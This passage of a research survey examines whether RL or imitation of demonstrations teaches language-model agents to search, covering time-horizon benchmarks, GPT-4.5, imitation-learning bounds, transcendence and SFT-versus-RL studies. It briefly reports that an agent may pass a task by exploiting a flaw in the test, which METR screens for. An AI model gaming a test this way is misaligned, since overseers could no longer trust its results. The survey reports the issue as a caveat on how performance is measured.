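At $p = 0.5$ the bracket equals one, so $h_a$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta_a$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a $\beta_a$ of about 1, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

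The table combines scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* with horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon for GPT-4.5 instead comes from OpenAI's system card and uses an earlier version of METR's method. A dash marks models that are not listed in METR's comparison of its old and new estimates.

| Model | Released | ECI (confidence interval) | 50% time horizon |
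|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 (fixed) | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 (129.7–139.7) | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | – |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.0 (135.7–142.8) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) | 60 minutes |
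| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) | about 30 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) | 121 minutes |

The index rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 12 in the next six months to o1. Most of the evidence for a jump comes from o1. The interval for o1-preview includes the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which did not use long reasoning, scored 134.1, about a point lower than o1-preview.

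Trends fitted to many models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that ECI scores grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. April 2024 is five months before the release of o1-preview, so either something else contributed to the acceleration or the estimated date is imprecise. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. In its later analysis, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the others predicted new results best on the ECI, the horizons and the mathematics index, though several other curves fitted nearly as well. In the two-line fit, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

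A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at this kind of task, and warns that the data include only about a year of models from before the change. If RL had taught models a general ability to improve over repeated attempts, some sign of it might have appeared here, so the result is weak evidence that the gains from RL were narrower.

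Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is part of search-and-exploit competence, but time horizons don't measure it separately from the other three. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to developers increasing their spending on RL from a small base. If this is right, growth will slow once RL takes up a large share of all computing. Such a slowdown would be hard to explain if RL had nothing to do with the acceleration.

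### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning RL

A better test would compare a model that received much more pretraining with one that received reasoning RL. OpenAI came close to providing such a test in February 2025 with GPT-4.5. OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as its largest model and the next step in scaling up pretraining, and says the model then received supervised fine-tuning and RL from human feedback similar to those used for GPT-4o. The system card gives a more than tenfold improvement in computational efficiency over GPT-4, but does not disclose how much more compute the pretraining took.

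OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on its risk evaluations, which include several agent tasks, and compared it with models it had trained with RL to reason. The strongest of these was deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model, so the reasoning models were all smaller.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | deep research 68% |
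| Setting up software and other tasks in a terminal | 40% | deep research 78% |
| SWE-Lancer, writing code for freelance jobs | 20% | o1 slightly lower, deep research about 46% |
| SWE-Lancer, choosing the best of several proposals | 44% | o1 slightly lower, deep research about 51% |
| MLE-bench, medals in machine-learning competitions | 11% | o1, o3-mini and deep research 11% |

More pretraining helped. GPT-4.5 scored 2 to 7 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and its time horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for GPT-4o under the method METR used at the time. On the Epoch index, GPT-4.5 scored about 7 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored about 5 points higher still. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the risk evaluations. GPT-4.5 was the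 largest of these models, so these results suggest that the size of the pretraining run was not the only thing that mattered.

The comparison does not show that pretraining had reached a limit. GPT-4.5 beat o1 on the freelance programming jobs and tied with every reasoning model on the machine-learning competitions, where the agent has 24 hours to design, build and train a model. These are long tasks on which trial and error should help. Of the results in the comparison, these two count most against the idea that reasoning RL makes a model a better agent in general.

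GPT-4.5 does not provide a controlled experiment either. OpenAI trained it partly on data derived from smaller, unidentified models, some of which could have been trained with RL. For the terminal tasks, OpenAI used a simple scaffold written for o1, and METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 in a scaffold also optimised for o1. Both scaffolds may have put GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage. On the machine-learning competitions, deep research used a different scaffold from GPT-4.5, and it is not publicly known how its pretraining compared with GPT-4.5's.

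### What else changed between the models

Scaffolds alone can produce differences in scores as large as those between generations of models. *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena results in which GPT-4 scored 15.0% in one agent system and 35.5% in another, and GPT-4o scored 19.2% and 37.2% in two others. The GPT-4o system that scored 19.2% used tree search, in which a program has the model propose several actions, explores the promising ones and backtracks from the rest. When such a system finds a solution, much of the ability to search and to exploit what the search finds is in the program. *Reflect before Act* uses a scaffold that makes the model review its previous actions before taking the next one. This raised success on WebShop from 29% with the ReAct method to about 61%, slightly above the human experts' 59.6%, without changing the model's weights.

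The effect is not always so large. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that does not write long reasoning, on GAIA's 165 public questions with two scaffolds. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% with one and 49.7% with the other. When METR ran the same tasks on new evaluation software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while the other four models' horizons rose or fell by smaller proportions.

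Reasoning models also write far more before they act, so they use more computing on each task. An agent that considers five possible causes of the invoice bug in its reasoning is doing a kind of search that an agent answering at once can't do. RL may have taught it to search, or only to keep writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, without letting it write out its reasoning. It put the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, on a different set of tasks from METR's. That is well above GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, so longer outputs probably don't account for all the progress since then. But Astra's pretraining also differs from GPT-4's, and the test was almost too easy to give a reliable estimate.

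A model labelled "non-reasoning" may still have received RL. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean, because longer outputs, heavier use of RL and more computing at run time all arrived within a few months. GPT-4.1 scored 50% on GAIA, more than three times the score of GPT-4 with plugins, although the question sets differ. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4.1, so any stage of training could account for the gain.

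Benchmarks built from public material can also be contaminated. SWE-bench takes its problems from open-source projects, so a model trained later may have read the official fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. The audit also found that, in more than half of the often-failed problems it examined, the tests rejected correct solutions. This lowers scores and limits how far the best models can outscore the others. Memorisation should most help the models with the most pretraining, so it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4.5 scored below smaller models.

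METR's tasks are mostly new or private, but the choice of tasks still affects the trend. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR has human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. It published these figures in January 2026, before it corrected an error in how it fitted its curves.

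These measures all count successes, and an agent can succeed without searching. METR observes that agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial. An agent that repairs the invoice on its first edit may have known the answer, or it may have exploited a flaw in the test. METR reviews suspicious runs to try to rule out the second possibility. Repeated attempts are also less informative than they seem, because on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and some of the time on the rest. Researchers use simpler tests to see whether a model can explore and then settle on what works, such as bandit problems, in which only exploration leads to a good score.

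The trend rules out the claim that models need RL to act as agents at all. PaLM acted over many steps in a new environment in 2022 without any RL, and scores kept rising before developers announced reasoning RL. The move to RL probably did matter, since progress sped up at about the same time, mainly in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results. But the trend cannot show whether RL gave models new abilities or made them use old ones more reliably, because no two of the large language models in this record are known to differ only in their RL, and either effect would raise the success rate on single attempts.

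### The measures in 2026

Several of these tests are now too easy to measure current models well. By November 2025, the leading model scored 154 on the Epoch index, about 12 points above o1. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task collection as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, argues that a curve of success at every task length summarises performance more completely than the 50% horizon alone.

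## Can a model trained on good trajectories do better than the trajectories?

Benchmark scores reflect every stage of training, so researchers have also studied imitation on its own. Early theory suggested that a model trained on good trajectories would often do much worse than the trajectories, especially on long tasks.

### How small errors grow

A coding agent's own commands determine what it sees next. Suppose an agent that learned from an engineer's logs edits the wrong line, and the code no longer runs. The engineer never made that edit, so her logs contain no example of how to recover from it. The agent is now more likely to make a second mistake, which would take it further from anything in the logs.

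Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Then over $T$ steps

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the imitator, $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator and $J$ is the expected total cost, so lower is better. The square comes from two factors of $T$. The chance of at least one error in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, and an agent that does not recover from its first error can incur cost on up to $T$ steps.

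With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 50$, the chance of any error is at most 5%, and the bound on the average loss is 2.5 steps. If the agent lost one step to each error and then recovered, it would lose only $\varepsilon T = 0.05$ steps on average. The 2.5-step bound is a worst case, and even an agent that never recovers from its first error loses about 1.25 steps on average, because the error often comes late. On some tasks, though, the loss does grow with the square of the length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of lost steps.

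*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert labels the situations that the imitator reaches, as in the expert corrections that help against self-delusion. The imitator retrains on all the examples so far, and after several rounds it has seen how to recover from its own mistakes. The extra cost is then about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the extra cost in the example is again 0.05. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

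DAgger depends on errors being easy to repair. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in error, even one that can question the expert, so the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not in one method of copying. DAgger also needs an expert who will comment on thousands of the agent's mistakes. RL also trains the agent in situations it actually reaches, but needs only a program that scores the result.

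### A more favourable analysis

The quadratic bound starts from a fixed error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how much an imitator can learn from a given number of trajectories when it trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

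$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is expected reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ is the largest total reward possible on a task. The formula does not include the length of the task. If the only reward for repairing the invoice is a 1 when the test passes, then $R = 1$ however many commands the repair takes. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ and the shortfall both grow with the length, but only linearly.

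The proof bounds the chance that the imitator and the expert disagree anywhere in a trajectory. They face the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's trajectories or the imitator's. When the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss summed over whole trajectories, the chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In the example above it was at most 5%, so on a task with a single pass-or-fail reward, the imitator's success rate can be at most 5 percentage points below the expert's, however badly it behaves after its first error.

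Language models meet some of the result's conditions but may not meet others. A language model uses the same weights at every step, as the favourable case requires. But the learner must also be able to represent the expert exactly. Engineers also do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can return when the expert varies and there is a reward at every step. They also assume that the learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on. An engineer who acts on a colleague's tip that the learner cannot see breaks this assumption, so the self-delusion problem that Ortega and colleagues described remains.

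*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert exactly. It proves that next-token prediction can give such a learner a worse model than the best one it could have chosen, and that the gap can widen as the sequence gets longer. Any objective that resembles next-token prediction has this weakness, but other ways of learning from the same data can in principle avoid it.

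Experiments by Foster and colleagues support a distinction between a task's length and its difficulty. They trained neural networks to imitate expert networks and varied how long each task lasted. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap in performance between imitator and expert did not grow with length. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the correct order, where a longer string also requires a more complicated expert. Software repair is probably more like the bracket task, since repairs that take longer are usually harder too.

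Foster and colleagues also constructed a task in which exploring helps an imitator. The expert follows one of two policies, and a situation it never visits reveals which one. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the right policy almost at once, while a learner that only reads the expert's trajectories has to wait for the rare moments when the two policies differ. DAgger doesn't help, because it doesn't seek out informative situations. The task is artificial, but it shows that good trajectories can omit the most informative action.

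### How an imitator can beat every demonstrator

These bounds limit how far an imitator falls behind the expert, but an imitator can also outperform the people it learns from if there are many of them and their mistakes differ. Suppose a position in a game allows seven moves, and every demonstrator plays the best one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly and samples from them will also play the best move 40% of the time, but if it always picks the most likely move, it will play the best one every time. Over five such positions in a row, it will play all five best moves, which each demonstrator does only about 1% of the time.

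Lowering the sampling temperature moves the model gradually from the first policy to the second. If the model gives move $y$ the probability $p(y)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays $y$ with probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

In the example, the best move has a 40% chance of being chosen at $\tau = 1$, 73% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 98% at $\tau = 0.25$.

The effect reverses when demonstrators share a mistake. If the other 60% of their moves are all the same wrong move, that move is the most likely one, and a model that always picks it is never right. A low temperature also doesn't help with a good move that is rare. In the earlier example of a chain of five familiar moves, the base model makes each move at the right moment only 4% of the time. Some other move will normally be more likely at each point, so lowering the temperature would make the chain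 even rarer.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proved that if all the experts face the same situations equally often, an imitator cannot beat the best of them without this kind of adjustment. A perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 gets the experts' average reward, which can't exceed the best expert's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using records of human games from the website Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in each record, training each one only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models no board or list of rules. To estimate each model's rating, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

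At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model with the lower ceiling was therefore rated about 450 to 500 points above the best player in its training data, a lead that would normally earn it over 90% of the available points in games against that player. At temperature 1, neither model beat its ceiling.

The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed it at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes scattered errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They found that players' choices in common positions varied least in the data with the highest ceiling. This fits their explanation, though they compared only three sets of games.

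Most of the improvement seems to have come from avoiding blunders. When the 1000-ceiling model sampled at the lowest temperature instead of temperature 1, its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by much more in a few positions. It chose Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, up from 23%. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

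### Combining what different people know

A model can also combine demonstrators in ways other than averaging. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. In one experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right, but their errors were independent. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer.

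Real experts often share misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. The model can still do better than any of them if people write mostly about what they know. Tax accountants write more about tax than programmers do, so a model will learn about tax mostly from accountants. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and found that the model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects.

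A model might also answer questions that none of its sources could. One expert may know which city a person was born in, and another may know who governs that city. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can join the two facts if a general rule for joining them is simpler to learn than a separate answer for every combination. This goes further than removing errors. A model could use the same kind of inference to find an invoice bug that neither of two writers had noticed.

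Averaging is harder for agents because it needs many demonstrators in similar situations, and two engineers' logs will seldom match after the first few commands. Chess has the same problem, because most middle-game positions occur only once in the data. The chess models must therefore have treated different positions as alike in ways that mattered. A coding agent would have to do the same with half-finished repairs, which vary more than chess positions.

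A low temperature helps when one action is best and the demonstrators only sometimes find it, but it may hurt when the most likely fix has just failed and the agent needs to try another. Low temperature may also have contributed to PaLM's loops on HotpotQA.

### Seventy-eight examples

Developers usually give demonstrations to a model that has already learned a lot from pretraining, so a few may have a large effect. In 2023 the LIMA project turned a pretrained model into an effective assistant with only 1,000 curated examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) describes this kind of fine-tuning as a "format teacher", meaning that it changes the form of the model's answers while relying on abilities the model already has.

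*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger claim about agents. The team collected 78 trajectories of software development and research work, mostly based on requests from working developers and researchers. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on each request until they succeeded. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on these trajectories. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on three existing collections of agent trajectories. They tested all the versions on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks.

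| Fine-tuning data for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2% |
| Web-agent trajectories | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| Code-agent trajectories | 10,000 | 47.8% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents need carefully chosen demonstrations, not large numbers of them. The table shows that more examples can be worse than fewer. But the 78 trajectories average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, so the dataset is larger than it sounds. They also come from the same command-line environment that the researchers used for the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with that environment's tools, which is unrelated to the number of examples.

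The test may also overlap with the training data. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their demonstrations with a request to build a web version of the board game Gomoku in five stages, from drawing the board to adding a strong computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks is also to build a web-based Gomoku game, from a basic interface to an advanced opponent. If the example request was among the 78 used for training, the model had already been trained on a version of one of the ten test tasks.

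Results on other benchmarks suggest that the general improvement is much smaller than the 28 points gained on AgencyBench. On seven scores for tool use, programming and scientific computing, GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7% without the command-line environment, and the fine-tuned model averaged 50.0%. With the environment, GLM-4.5 averaged about 42% on the same scores, and the fine-tuned model about 46%.

It is hard to tell from this experiment whether the examples taught GLM-4.5 a new behaviour or drew out one it already had. Its developers had already designed it for reasoning, coding and work as an agent. The same 78 examples raised the score of a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0% to 34.3%, which is still below the larger model's score before any fine-tuning. So the starting model mattered a great deal, although a larger model may also learn more from each example.

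A better test would sample the original model hundreds of times on each task to see whether it sometimes succeeds in the way the fine-tuned model usually does. AgencyBench allowed only three rounds per task. On the available evidence, the 78 examples probably did more to draw out abilities the model already had and adapt them to one environment than to teach new ones. Anything new they did teach came from GPT-5, which had itself been trained with RL, so the experiment can't show that imitation would have been enough without RL at some earlier stage.

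### Following a rule that changes

Demonstrations can also damage what a model already knows, as Chu and colleagues found when they changed the rules of a card game after training. The model has to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24, using each card once. The prompt gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10 each during training, but values of 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

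In their other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text-only version and one with images. Chu and colleagues used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that handles both text and images. They first gave it some SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a consistent format, and then compared further SFT with RL.

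The table shows the percentage of card hands solved and the percentage of individual navigation steps that were correct, both under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The harm from SFT is more striking than the benefit from RL. After RL, the model solved only a few more hands of cards and still failed at most of them. After SFT, a model that had got four out of five text navigation steps right got almost none right, presumably because it kept giving compass directions when the prompt no longer allowed them.

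Chu and colleagues conclude that SFT memorises its training data while RL learns general rules, but the reward alone doesn't explain why the model could still follow a new rule after RL. In the card game they used, a king counted as 10 in every training hand under both methods. A model that ignored the stated rule and always used 10 would have matched the examples in SFT and earned full reward in RL. The starting model already had some ability to follow new rules, and a large part of the difference is that SFT destroyed this ability while RL did not.

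### Why reinforcement learning disturbs less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this kind of damage in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, already tuned to follow instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They made dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO, varying the training settings to compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. The RL versions kept nearly all of their earlier performance on unrelated tests. The SFT versions got worse at the old tasks as they improved on the new one, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

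The best predictor of this forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of distance as in the two-part formula for the next-token loss. A simple curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Developers can measure the quantity without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

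RL tends to keep this distance small because it trains on the model's own attempts. Suppose the original model repairs the invoice by changing the rounding in 30% of attempts, repairs it by moving the discount in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Its passing attempts will contain about three rounding repairs for every discount repair, and training on them can teach it to succeed by doing more of what it already did. If it trains instead on the logs of an engineer who rewrote the whole tax module, which the model would do once in a thousand attempts, SFT has to move it much further to reach the same success rate.

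To find out whether the distance or the algorithm was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so the network could answer "2" or "8" for a picture of a 4. They could therefore calculate which set of fully correct labels was closest to the network's original answers. The network forgot less after SFT on those labels than after RL. They also found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did as well as RL at learning the new task without forgetting.

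Shenfeld and colleagues also considered a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), who attribute RL's advantage to learning from failed attempts. Shenfeld's team compared methods that differed in whether they used the model's own attempts and whether they made bad answers less likely. A method that used the model's own attempts but did not make the failures less likely stayed close to the original model, as GRPO did. This favours the Shenfeld team's explanation, at least for models of the size they tested.

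These experiments limit what we can conclude from Chu and colleagues' results. The difference between SFT and RL depends partly on who wrote the examples, and developers can change who writes them without changing the training objective. They can also make the examples more varied. If some training hands had counted a king as 10 and others as 13, the model would have had to use the stated rule to predict the answer.

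*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, takes a similar approach. It accepts that RL generalises better but proposes to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can improve small models' reasoning more than RL does.

RL tends to stay close to the original model partly because it reinforces repairs that the model already makes occasionally. As a result, it will rarely learn a repair that the model almost never tries, such as the rewrite of the tax module.

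## Can a model learn to search from examples of searching?

The engineer's log in the earlier examples showed no failed attempts. She may have made two wrong edits before the repair, but demonstrations usually leave such edits out. If the log includes them, the same next-token training can teach the model to imitate the search as well as its result.

### Leaving the mistakes in

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by adding 74 and 24 to get 98, adding 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtracting 80 from 98. A record of that solution contains three steps. One of the search records for the same puzzle goes through nearly 30 intermediate results before it reaches 18 by a different route, returning to earlier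 results when a line of calculation doesn't lead to the target.

Simple programs generated the search records using 12 strategies. Some strategies followed one line of calculation to its end before backing up, others pursued several at once, and all used rules of thumb to decide which lines looked promising. Gandhi and colleagues trained one transformer from scratch on 500,000 of these records, only 57% of which reached the target. They trained an identical transformer on 500,000 correct solutions that included no searching. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51% of the puzzles, compared with 26% for the model trained on solutions.

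Part of this gap comes from the number of tries. The model trained on solutions writes one sequence of three operations, while the model trained on search records can write many and is marked correct if any of them is right. Sampling the first model many times would have made the comparison fairer. But the search records probably also made the task easier to learn, because they spell out the working. The model trained on solutions has to choose the right first operation without any written working, which resembles the choice that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models never learned to make.

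The model trained on searches did slightly worse than the average of the programs it imitated. But the programs could look up the result of each operation, while the model had to calculate it and made about two arithmetic errors per search.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained this model on its own attempts, using two methods. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its successful attempts, which is close to the simplest form of RL. APA is a more elaborate RL method, and its reward depended on the length of the search as well as its success. STaR raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and APA by about 6, much less than the 25 points gained by training on searches instead of solutions.

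The improved models also solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The strategies discard options by fixed rules, so a model that mixes the rules or departs from them at random may find solutions that every strategy discards. The models reached these new solutions using arithmetic and backtracking that were already in the demonstrations.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a later method that uses failed searches to teach better solutions. The method inserts a failed search before each step of the best solution, so that the text reads as if the model had found the solution by searching. This text is also close to what the model would write by itself, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that such examples cause less forgetting.

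### Imitating an agent that is still learning

A search record covers one problem, but Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) imitated whole learning processes in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran RL on many separate tasks and saved what the agents did, from their first clumsy attempts to their final competent ones. They then trained a single transformer to predict each action from a stretch of the agent's earlier observations, actions and rewards, applying the next-token loss only to actions.

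The data differs from that used in ordinary imitation because it shows an agent gradually improving over successive attempts during its training. To predict the agent's next action accurately, the transformer has to infer from the earlier attempts how the agent has improved.

One of the tests was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts in the centre, has 20 steps per attempt, knows only its own position and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. In a new room, the transformer explored during its first attempts and used what it had found in later ones, although its weights never changed. It showed the first signs of learning when its context held about one attempt, but needed a context of two to four attempts to learn nearly optimally.

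Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer only on trajectories from agents that had finished learning, and in most environments it failed to explore. A finished agent already knows where the goal is and goes straight there, so its trajectories contain no searching. Ortega and colleagues warned about this situation, in which the expert acts on knowledge the imitator lacks. Learning histories largely avoid the problem because each one starts with an agent that doesn't know where the goal is.

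The transformer coped with some quite unfamiliar tasks. In a game with an invisible key and an invisible door, fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements appeared in training, but it performed almost optimally on arrangements that were mostly new. In a ten-armed bandit, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and on even-numbered arms in the test, where the transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. A network that had learned to explore through RL handled the familiar version but not the reversed one, so imitation generalised better than RL in this case.

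The transformer also learned new tasks from fewer attempts than the RL agents had needed. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from each history, so that the recorded agent seemed to improve in larger steps, and the transformer learned to improve faster than the real agent had. The original agents eventually reached slightly higher scores. RL had produced the search that the transformer imitated, except in the bandit experiment, where the histories came from UCB, a fixed rule for choosing arms.

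### Learning to experiment

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) used an expert that did not learn from rewards. Their task has five variables, A to E, connected by a different pattern of causes in each episode. The expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned by predicting the expert's actions and took no actions itself until the test.

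In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E, and the agent had to discover this and use it to raise E. The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's plan more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far.

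The experiments were the easy part to imitate, because the expert always worked through the variables in order. A second, harder version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

These results show that a model trained on passive data can learn more than correlations, contrary to a common argument. Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data can include records of other people's experiments, and the web contains many of them in scientific papers and accounts of debugging. The model still has to run its own experiments to learn about a new situation. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that have also learned from their own actions to have more robust strategies.

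Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by changing one object at a time and observing the result. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new feature, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also chosen examples that worked well for the two familiar features. Still, this is direct evidence that a model can experiment and use the results without any RL, provided that the prompt includes demonstrations.

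### Habits that RL can strengthen

If a model can learn to search by imitation, RL can build on that ability. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, again using Countdown. They gave the same RL training to two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

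Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking a result (verification), giving up an approach that isn't working (backtracking), aiming for an intermediate result first (setting subgoals), and reasoning from the target to the starting numbers (backward chaining). Before any RL, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

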